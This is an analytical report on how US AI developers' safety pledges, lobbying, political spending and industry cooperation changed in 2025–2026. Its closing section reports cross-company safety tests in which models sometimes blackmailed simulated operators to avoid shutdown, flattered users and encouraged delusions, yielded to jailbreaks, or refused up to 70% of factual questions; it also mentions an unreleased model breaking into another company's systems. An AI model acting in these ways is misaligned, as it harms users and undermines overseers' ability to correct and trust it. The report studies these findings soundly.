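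Anthropic would accept a federal law that replaced state laws, provided that the federal law was strong enough. OpenAI and Google also said they wanted a single national framework. The companies disagreed largely about whether Congress should block state laws before it wrote a federal standard. If it does, developers may operate for years under neither. If it waits until it has agreed on a standard, developers must deal with many different state laws in the meantime. Each company preferred the delay it considered less dangerous. OpenAI, which had far more consumers in every state than Anthropic, may also have preferred the delay that would cost it less.

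The administration treated Anthropic's position as hostile. After David Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture in October 2025, Amodei responded by listing matters on which Anthropic and the White House agreed, including much of the Action Plan, but he kept the company's position on state laws. Other developers could see from the exchange that the administration might attack a company for disagreeing in public, even one that supported most of its programme.

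### Rival political funds

The disagreement moved into election campaigns in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network began with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were among the other large donors.

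A rival network, Public First, followed some months later. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, wants AI companies to be more open with the public, supports export controls on AI chips, and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, warning in its announcement that criminals were already using AI to automate cyberattacks and that powerful systems could act outside their users' control (Anthropic, 2026). The company had raised similar concerns much more discreetly in its letter to the White House eleven months earlier.

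News reports such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the gift as money for candidates. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it said that neither donation could be used to influence an election and that both were for public education and policy work. The restriction matters legally, but less in practice than it might seem, because a group that can pay its policy staff with Anthropic's money can more easily ask other donors to pay for campaigns. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only the first $20 million of that had come from Anthropic.

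Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money. The money on OpenAI's side came from its president and its investors, so the contest was not simply one company against another. But senior people at two members of the Frontier Model Forum were now funding campaigns against each other's preferred laws.

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, more than two-fifths of it for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

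After the primaries both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. One observer, Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

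Some of this hostility had appeared in the comments on the Action Plan. Carvão and colleagues found 463 comments from outside the industry that made no detailed proposals and mostly expressed strong opposition to AI. Many of the commenters saw AI as theft from artists and a threat to jobs.

Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Democrats took control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed part of their success to anger about data centres. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against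 regulation. However, its own Republican candidates had done no better, and people who vote against data centres do not necessarily support testing models.

OpenAI's employees had turned against the spending before the election. At the start of October, Brockman told them that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Internal messages obtained by Lovely (2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*) show that he backed out because of pressure from staff. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

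Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups before the election. The centre, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, treats the donations from both camps as an attempt by a very small group to choose its own regulators. That criticism is fair, since Anthropic's donations also help to decide who writes the rules for it, but the combined total obscures the fact that the two camps wanted opposite laws.

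### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic also disagreed with the Defense Department, one of its largest potential customers, over how the department could use its Claude models. The department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. At the end of February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued over the designation.

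OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said it contained similar limits and that the government should not have applied the label to Anthropic. His criticism supported Anthropic, but OpenAI had also taken business that Anthropic had just lost for refusing the government's terms. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX had their own agreements on classified work by May.

Employees were more willing than their companies to support a competitor. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their managers to hold to the same two restrictions, and some later backed Anthropic's case in a court brief. They saw that the Pentagon could play the companies against each other, but would fail if all the companies refused. The companies did not refuse together. They had no joint commitment on military use to invoke, and the government, which might have asked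 for one, was this time the customer.

The 2023 promises did not cover surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the dispute was only partly about safety in that sense. But it shows how far Anthropic would go to keep a public position. After a year of presenting its concerns in terms of national security, the company accepted a serious conflict with the national security establishment over two contract clauses.

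### Changed beliefs or changed incentives

By autumn 2026 developers were again warning openly of severe risks, less than two years after they went quiet in 2025. Six companies signed the White House accord on super intelligence on 29 September, and Campaign Legal Center noted the same day that some industry insiders saw a real possibility that AI would destroy humankind. Developers may have gone quiet because the 2025 reversal changed what their leaders believed, or only because it changed what was in their interest to say.

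Altman's account supports the view that his beliefs changed. He told Schatz that experience had made him more afraid of bad regulation. He had some grounds for this, since hundreds of millions of people had started to use ChatGPT in the two years since his first testimony without the kind of catastrophe that would justify a licensing agency. OpenAI's opposition to the California bill in 2024 is also consistent with a change of belief, because no one in the White House was then asking companies to stop talking about safety.

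A loss of belief in severe risks does not easily explain the timing of the new vocabulary. Developers who had stopped believing in those risks would have had little reason to ask for government testing through the Forum in March 2025, or to spend that summer helping American and British testers attack their products. OpenAI began working with the British on biological weapons risks the same month Altman told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous. Its engineers evidently still took the danger seriously, but a chief executive could no longer gain anything in Washington by mentioning it.

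The same scepticism should apply to what the companies said in 2023. Altman risked little by calling for licensing when the White House and both parties in the Senate wanted to hear it and OpenAI could expect to qualify. The companies' shared position that year may therefore have overstated how much regulation they wanted. If so, part of their later retreat brought their public positions into line with what they had thought all along.

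Anthropic's position is hard to explain by incentives alone. It faced the same president as its competitors and adapted its language as they did, but it kept asking for binding rules and drew an official campaign against it. A position that costs a company money is better evidence of belief than one that earns it praise. Even so, Anthropic's incentives differed from OpenAI's. Many of its employees had joined because of its reputation for caution, and many of its customers are businesses that value reliability, so it would have lost something by falling silent.

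Developers' renewed warnings in 2026 fit both explanations. Models had become much more dangerous, especially in cyberattacks, which would have made a sincere person more worried. But developers' incentives had also changed, because the White House was calling them together again and voters had shown that they disliked the industry. Overall, the evidence favours incentives as the explanation for what developers said and when they said it. It also suggests that OpenAI turned against licensing partly because of a real change of mind that began before Trump returned.

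If that is right, the reversal weakened developers' willingness to commit themselves publicly more than it weakened their private concern about severe risks. This matters because a company can act on a competitor's public request for a rule, or shame the competitor for going back on it, but cannot rely on concerns that the competitor's executives keep private.

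## Whether developers kept their safety pledges

A company's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its executives' statements to senators. To check a pledge, an outsider needs a written criterion that the company can fail, public evidence of what the company did, and a rule for scoring that evidence. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 provided very little of this. For example, companies promised the White House that they would protect children, but nobody defined how much protection would be enough. Researchers later had to write the criteria themselves.

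### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues published the most thorough attempt to measure compliance in August 2025. They broke the eight promises into 30 indicators based on their wording and gave each of the sixteen signatories one point or none on every indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only for evidence it had itself published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and news reports did not count.

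To earn the point for sharing information with governments, for example, a company had to share something the public did not already know about safety risks, a model's capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards. It had to do so mainly for safety reasons, through a lasting arrangement that it had actively entered into.

Of the signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because they had agreed to show the AI Safety Institute their unreleased models. Palantir works closely with the US government, but as a software supplier, which did not count as sharing safety information. Stability AI had taken part in a Senate forum on AI, but the Senate had initiated it and it was not a continuing arrangement. Salesforce had written more than 20 articles that officials might find useful, but anyone could read them. Membership of the institute's consortium was not enough either, because the researchers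 found no sign that companies gave the government non-public information there.

Two out of sixteen is a fair reading of the public record, but it probably understates what the government learned, because major developers also answered a confidential Commerce Department survey in 2024 that the researchers could not see. The count would probably be higher today, since Google and Microsoft signed testing agreements in May 2026. Companies therefore did more on this promise after the 2025 reversal than before it, which was possible only because the government still wanted to test models. Their record is weaker where they had to act alone. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

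All sixteen companies passed a related indicator for joining a safety standards forum, because they all belonged to the institute's consortium. They would still have passed in 2025, when the consortium had become inactive, because the yes-or-no score covered only whether a company had joined.

Across all 30 indicators, companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, all above 60%, and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Forum membership helped companies earn points on two of the 30 indicators, but this could explain only about a fifth of the gap. The rest probably arose because the members build the most powerful models, for which the White House had written the promises, and can afford the staff to test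 them.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also report an average of 23%, in which Palantir, which does not appear to build frontier models, is given full marks by default instead of a zero. Low scores are weaker evidence here than elsewhere, because companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Still, at least one developer had published something on each of the three security indicators, so companies that disclosed nothing chose not to.

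The study covers a single point in time, and its evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it cannot show any change after January 2025. It also has no score from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. It does provide a baseline. Before the reversal, when the White House wanted the commitments kept and regulation was a real prospect, the companies had publicly documented only about half of what they had promised, so the reversal cannot explain those gaps.

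### Delivery on the Seoul commitments

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, is easier to check. In March, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks. Twenty companies had signed by then, including four that joined after the original sixteen.

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six companies had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none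 in June 2026.

All the leading American developers therefore met the deadline, which fell in the same weeks that their government was losing interest. This demanded little of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published frameworks in 2023, before they were asked to at Seoul. The deadline probably mattered more to companies such as Meta and Amazon, which had no framework when they signed. It also seems to have had some force because no company published late, and after it passed, nobody with influence repeated the request to the six companies that had missed it. US policy can hardly be the main reason those six failed to publish, because five of them are based outside the United States. One of the five, Mistral, is based in France, which hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due.

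Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks and found that a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would reach 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Most signatories had thus kept the promise to publish, but the assessment found their commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether a company had kept them.

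According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice by mid-2026, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. The ratings for Anthropic and Meta are based largely on the companies' own reports.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI kept its promise to have a safety framework but changed what the framework required on 15 April 2025, less than three months after the reversal began. It had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025).

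OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the company's risk grades with two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new ways of causing such harm, and it needs safeguards while still in development. The old and new rules are hard to compare because the new ones depend mostly on whether OpenAI's leaders judge the safeguards sufficient.

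The new framework also contained a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so. The company would:

- confirm that the risk landscape had really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
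- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI presented this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Presumably it reasoned that holding back a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. Anthropic's finding about DeepSeek's R1 a month earlier had suggested that this scenario was plausible.

The argument is reasonable for a single company but becomes dangerous when several adopt it. If one developer releases a risky model with hardly any safeguards, a second may relax its own rules as long as it stays somewhat safer than the first, and a third may do the same. Both can truthfully say that they are more careful than the first company, even as their standards fall towards its level. OpenAI's third condition is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

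Competition best explains the clause, since the clause is about competition. If the government had required safeguards of every developer, the clause would have been largely unnecessary, but Biden's order had not done that either.

OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the use of models for political manipulation, from the risks its framework covers. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Its stated reason was that persuasion did not meet its new criteria, which required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The change suited an administration that distrusted work on misinformation, but nothing shows that OpenAI made it for that reason.

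### Late and missing safety reports

That same spring, two releases raised doubts about whether developers were keeping their promise to report publicly on significant new models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card, a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the delay was because the release was only experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

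Neither explanation is absurd, because the companies had promised reports on "significant" releases without setting a deadline, so each could decide which releases counted and when to publish. But people were already using the experimental Gemini while outsiders had no access to test results, which defeats much of the purpose of a report.

Competition is again the most likely cause. Developers were releasing models every few weeks, and writing up the tests takes time. Federal policy may have played a small part, because in the spring of 2025 companies had little reason to expect federal officials to complain. A rule requiring the card on the day of release would have settled both cases.

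### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the most serious change because it had made the strictest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set "AI Safety Levels", which matched levels of capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

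The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise with a safety roadmap, risk reports with provision for outside review, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. The reports appear every three to six months and explain how the company decided whether to continue development. According to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic would now consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

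Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. One executive told Time, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the more flexible approach as better than the company binding itself to fixed commitments.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. A promise to stop is valuable mainly because it will be hard to keep, so a company that withdraws it when keeping it becomes harder has given the public very little.

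Anthropic can reasonably argue that if the most cautious developer stops alone, less cautious ones will build the next generation of models, and the world may be no safer. The company also continued to show restraint in practice. Within months, it restricted access to Mythos instead of releasing the model generally. But without a promise, other developers have less reason to rely on that restraint continuing.

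The evidence that federal policy contributed is strongest for this revision, because Anthropic itself cited the lack of regulation. The United States had no binding safety law in 2023 either, when Anthropic promised to stop even if its competitors did not. But the company could then treat that promise as a stopgap until rules bound everyone, and by 2026 such rules seemed much further off. Competition was the immediate reason for the revision, and the federal reversal probably made competitive pressure harder to resist. Anthropic released its new policy in the same week that its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, but it did not give way in that dispute.

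Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also weakened its own. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, four of the five leading American developers had weakened their commitments. The fifth, xAI, had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. These policies are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot contain, because that promise included no exception for the behaviour of competitors.

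In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. All three made a pause conditional on other well-resourced companies in both the United States and China also stopping, under terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objected that nobody had defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

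### Stricter frameworks and an actual pause

Some changes strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company to the risks its framework covers. Meta's April 2026 version covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI had introduced numerical thresholds by late 2025, although the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised its framework for covering few risks. Anthropic's risk reports also give outsiders more to examine than a promise alone.

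The 2026 edition links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and some US states. If that is right, the companies were adding detail that laws would soon require while withdrawing promises to stop, which no law required. Better understanding of the risks must also have helped, particularly with misalignment, which was hard to write rules about before anyone had seen much of it.

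In August 2026, OpenAI's framework visibly affected what the company did. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the decision to slow down. Early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also stopped a significant number of research tasks involving Astra or cyberattacks until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools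 and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

This was roughly what OpenAI had promised in April 2025, when it wrote that Critical models need safeguards during development. The company does not appear to have used its clause about rivals to avoid the delay. A company whose model has just hacked another business would have strong legal and commercial reasons to slow down even without a framework, though OpenAI insisted that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Both the framework and these other reasons probably mattered, so the case is still evidence that frameworks sometimes restrain developers. The technical danger explains the pause better than federal policy does, because no federal rule required it.

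The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The first version of OpenAI's framework made that team responsible for evaluating models, monitoring risks and reporting to an internal safety group. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI disbanded the team weeks before a model first approached the highest threshold.

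OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios. In late September the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers early guidelines for these documents but describes the framework for producing them as unfinished. The new rules could turn out stricter or looser than the old ones. OpenAI wrote the old thresholds when reaching them was a long way off, and they are much harder to honour now.

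### Grades before and after the reversal

Repeated measurements are the best way to find out whether conduct changed after January 2025. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of an index in which independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. The first edition appeared in December 2024, just before Trump took office, so it is a useful baseline.

| Developer | December 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
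|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | F |

Four of the five developers have higher grades from the Future of Life Institute than they had before the reversal. All five improved in the first year. Since then, Meta has improved slightly, while OpenAI and xAI have slipped. OpenAI's recent decline is tiny, and its score of 2.28 is so close to the boundary that the institute lists its grade as C in one place and C+ in another.

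These grades are an imperfect measure of how safety practices changed. The institute campaigns on extreme risks and has changed its indicators since 2024. In 2026 it added two, on major incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its testing was as good as before. The reviewers also rely mostly on what companies publish, so a developer can improve its grade by describing old practices more fully. Even so, the index does not show a collapse in safety practices after the White House stopped asking about them.

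The gaps between companies are also much larger than the changes over time. Anthropic and xAI worked under the same president and competed in the same market, yet by 2026 Anthropic had a C+ and xAI had an F. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which for the first time did not return the institute's survey. Wang and colleagues had found a similar spread under Biden. A company's own priorities evidently matter more to its safety record than who is president, although federal policy may still affect how far the least careful company can fall behind.

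The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, measures how much developers disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score rose to 58 out of 100 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall reflects new questions and the addition of companies that disclose little, such as xAI and DeepSeek. Competition is a likely cause of the rest, since details of how a company built its model help its rivals. The decline also makes other scores in this field less reliable, because outsiders who find no evidence that a company kept a promise cannot tell whether it broke the promise or stopped publishing the evidence.

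## Industry bodies and direct cooperation between rivals

While developers were publishing less about their models, some of them began to share more with one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that leading developers had founded in 2023, announced that all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about dangers. In July 2023 the six had promised the White House only that they would "work toward" such sharing. They made that promise concrete two months after Trump revoked Biden's order, although the White House was no longer asking about it.

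### The information-sharing agreement

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and ways of corrupting its training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people behind them;
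- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to act without human direction.

The stated priorities of the government's testing centre included no equivalent to the last item on that list. The agreement also lets a company warn its competitors of a flaw that government testers have reported only to that company.

The 2025 reversal did not prompt the agreement. The Forum said it had spent "the past year" working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers, so drafting began in about March 2024, under Biden. The new policy could still have stopped it, since any of the six could have decided that an unpopular safety project was no longer worth the legal risk. None did, but most of the work was complete by January 2025, and finishing the agreement was easier than starting one would have been.

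The agreement restricts how recipients may use shared information, to protect members' trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, repairing safeguards, detecting attackers and planning for emergencies. A member that learns of a new jailbreak may generate training data from it to fix the same weakness in its own model, but it may not use a competitor's disclosure simply to make its product more capable.

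In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported on the agreement's first year. Members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, and the *Progress Update* said this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test questions on "dual-use" prompts, which could equally come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

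These claims are hard to assess because the Forum did not say how many disclosures there were, describe any particular flaw or name any model that a company had changed as a result. It has an obvious reason to withhold details, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether members share their most embarrassing discoveries or mainly material they would have published anyway. In its early trials, the Forum shared the second kind, making sure that researchers at other companies heard about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its products.

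The Forum's founders also wanted a channel to governments, but progress on that has been slower. In May 2026 the Forum was still "exploring" how to share information with government partners. It also warned that companies would share less if anything they told one another could trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator. This concern about incentives is fair, though it also suits companies that would rather have fewer such duties.

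### Money, publications and the board

The Frontier Model Forum grew after the reversal by every measure it publishes except membership. The table uses figures from the Forum's *Annual Report* and counts of the dated items in its *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Operating revenue | $2 million (fiscal 2024) | $3 million (fiscal 2025) |
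| AI Safety Fund grants | $4 million to 12 recipients (first round) | More than $5.2 million to 11 recipients (November 2025) |
| Issue briefs and technical reports | 8 in the 18 months before the reversal | 15 in the 18 months after it |
| Members | 6 | 6 |

Some of this growth was bound to happen, since an organisation founded in July 2023 could not have published much that year. But the companies kept the Forum active after it stopped being politically useful.

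The sums are small: if the Forum's six members paid all of the three million dollars in equal shares, each would pay half a million. Anthropic's first donation to Public First Action, a group on one side of the political fight over AI regulation, was nearly seven times the Forum's annual revenue. Programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of the Forum's spending over the two years, and administration for most of the rest.

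The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers. The Forum's four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with several charitable donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, so the industry provides only part of the money. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with laboratory photographs, that measures whether a model can help someone fix failing experiments with viruses. Such practical advice is more worrying than textbook knowledge because it is what amateurs lack. Another grant paid for about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons.

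In June 2025, the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that managed the fund, announced that it was closing. The Forum took over and awarded the second round itself. The two rounds account for about $9.2 million of the $12 million fund, and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrower projects. A third round of the same size would require new contributions.

The companies come closest to common standards in the Forum's publications. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that developers should make public, those that only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay private. Another, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. Since members write their own safety frameworks, a shared threshold makes those frameworks easier to compare. But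 the brief is guidance that members are not required to follow.

More recent work covers AI agents, cyberattacks and testing in several languages. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the scoring system that security engineers use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the rating depends on how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A common scale would let companies decide which of their competitors' warnings to deal with first.

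Each member has one seat on the Forum's board, and there are no outside directors. Most of the six directors listed in the annual report run policy or public affairs at their companies, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. They have the authority to speak to governments, but they do not decide when a model is released. An outside director could at least have objected when several members weakened their safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026.

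The Forum has a policy against lobbying and did not become the lobby that Fortune had thought it might. Its executive director, Meserole, told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that he would not argue for particular measures. Members that want to influence elections or legislation can do so through other organisations.

### Who stayed outside

The Forum has had the same six members since May 2024, when Amazon and Meta joined. Meserole named the same six in June 2026, and the Forum had announced no new members by September. xAI is the only leading American developer that is not a member. Mistral and the Chinese developers have not joined either.

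An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. xAI easily meets the first requirement. The second would be harder to meet because the Future of Life Institute gave the company an F. There is no public sign that xAI has applied.

Requiring a safety record protects the Forum's reputation and gives members some confidence that others will not abuse what they learn. It also excludes the developers that most need the information. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so an attacker who finds the members' products well defended can try xAI's. In February 2026 the Forum said it would test sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

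If the Trump administration had wanted a complete membership, it could have asked xAI to join. It was close to xAI's owner for part of this period and was a customer of the company, but it does not appear to have asked.

### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026 the Forum's members found a subject on which they could readily cooperate, "adversarial distillation" by Chinese companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. Many developers legitimately do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone does it to a competitor's model on a large scale and against the terms of service.

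Companies are better able to detect attempts to copy their models when they work together. If a copier spreads requests over thousands of accounts at three developers, the accounts may look like ordinary customers to each developer, but the pattern is plain to anyone who can see the requests to all three.

Meserole made the safety case to Congress, arguing that a copied model acquires much of the original's ability but not its safeguards, and that if the copier releases the weights, anyone can use it for attacks without a developer noticing. Anthropic's test of DeepSeek's R1 had suggested that this danger was real.

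Yet the three companies would have wanted to stop the copying even if every copy had been safe. They spend billions on training models, and a competitor that uses their outputs to get similar results can undercut them. Reporting copying is also much less awkward than other disclosures the Forum handles, such as jailbreak reports, in which a company admits a weakness in its own product. All three companies gain from sharing the information, and the firm that loses is a foreign one outside the Forum.

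The effort also suited an administration that wanted to protect American AI from China. It shows that rivals can work together quickly without an outside body to convene them when their commercial interests coincide, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would do so when safety requires them to give something up.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The most unusual cooperation after the reversal took place outside the Forum. Without being asked by any government, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in June and early July 2025, and each published its findings on 27 August.

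Each company gave the other API access to models that were already on the market, and relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic looked mainly for bad behaviour in long, simulated situations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help a simulated user with plainly harmful projects, including drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users when it should not have, and in some conversations models eventually encouraged a user's apparent delusions. All the models, including Anthropic's, at least sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operator to avoid being shut down when the scenario gave them a strong motive and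 an easy opportunity.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, told the truth and avoided scheming. The models prioritized instructions well and were slightly better than o3 at protecting a developer's confidential instructions, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. They declined to answer as many as 70% of one set of factual questions, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. OpenAI's models answered far more questions and got more of them wrong.

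Neither company came out clearly ahead, and each published findings favorable to its competitor, which makes the results more believable. Anthropic, for example, judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its tests. Staff from another company use different tests and have no attachment to the model, so they may notice faults that its developer has grown used to.

The exercise tested models that were already public, so its results could not delay a release or change the safeguards before launch. Each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better, so the scores are not a fair comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic were also used to letting government testers examine their models. Companies without that experience might have found testing by a rival much harder to accept.

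Commercial rivalry strained the arrangement almost immediately. At the beginning of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service. The arrangement survived only because Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety evaluations, and the joint results appeared as planned.

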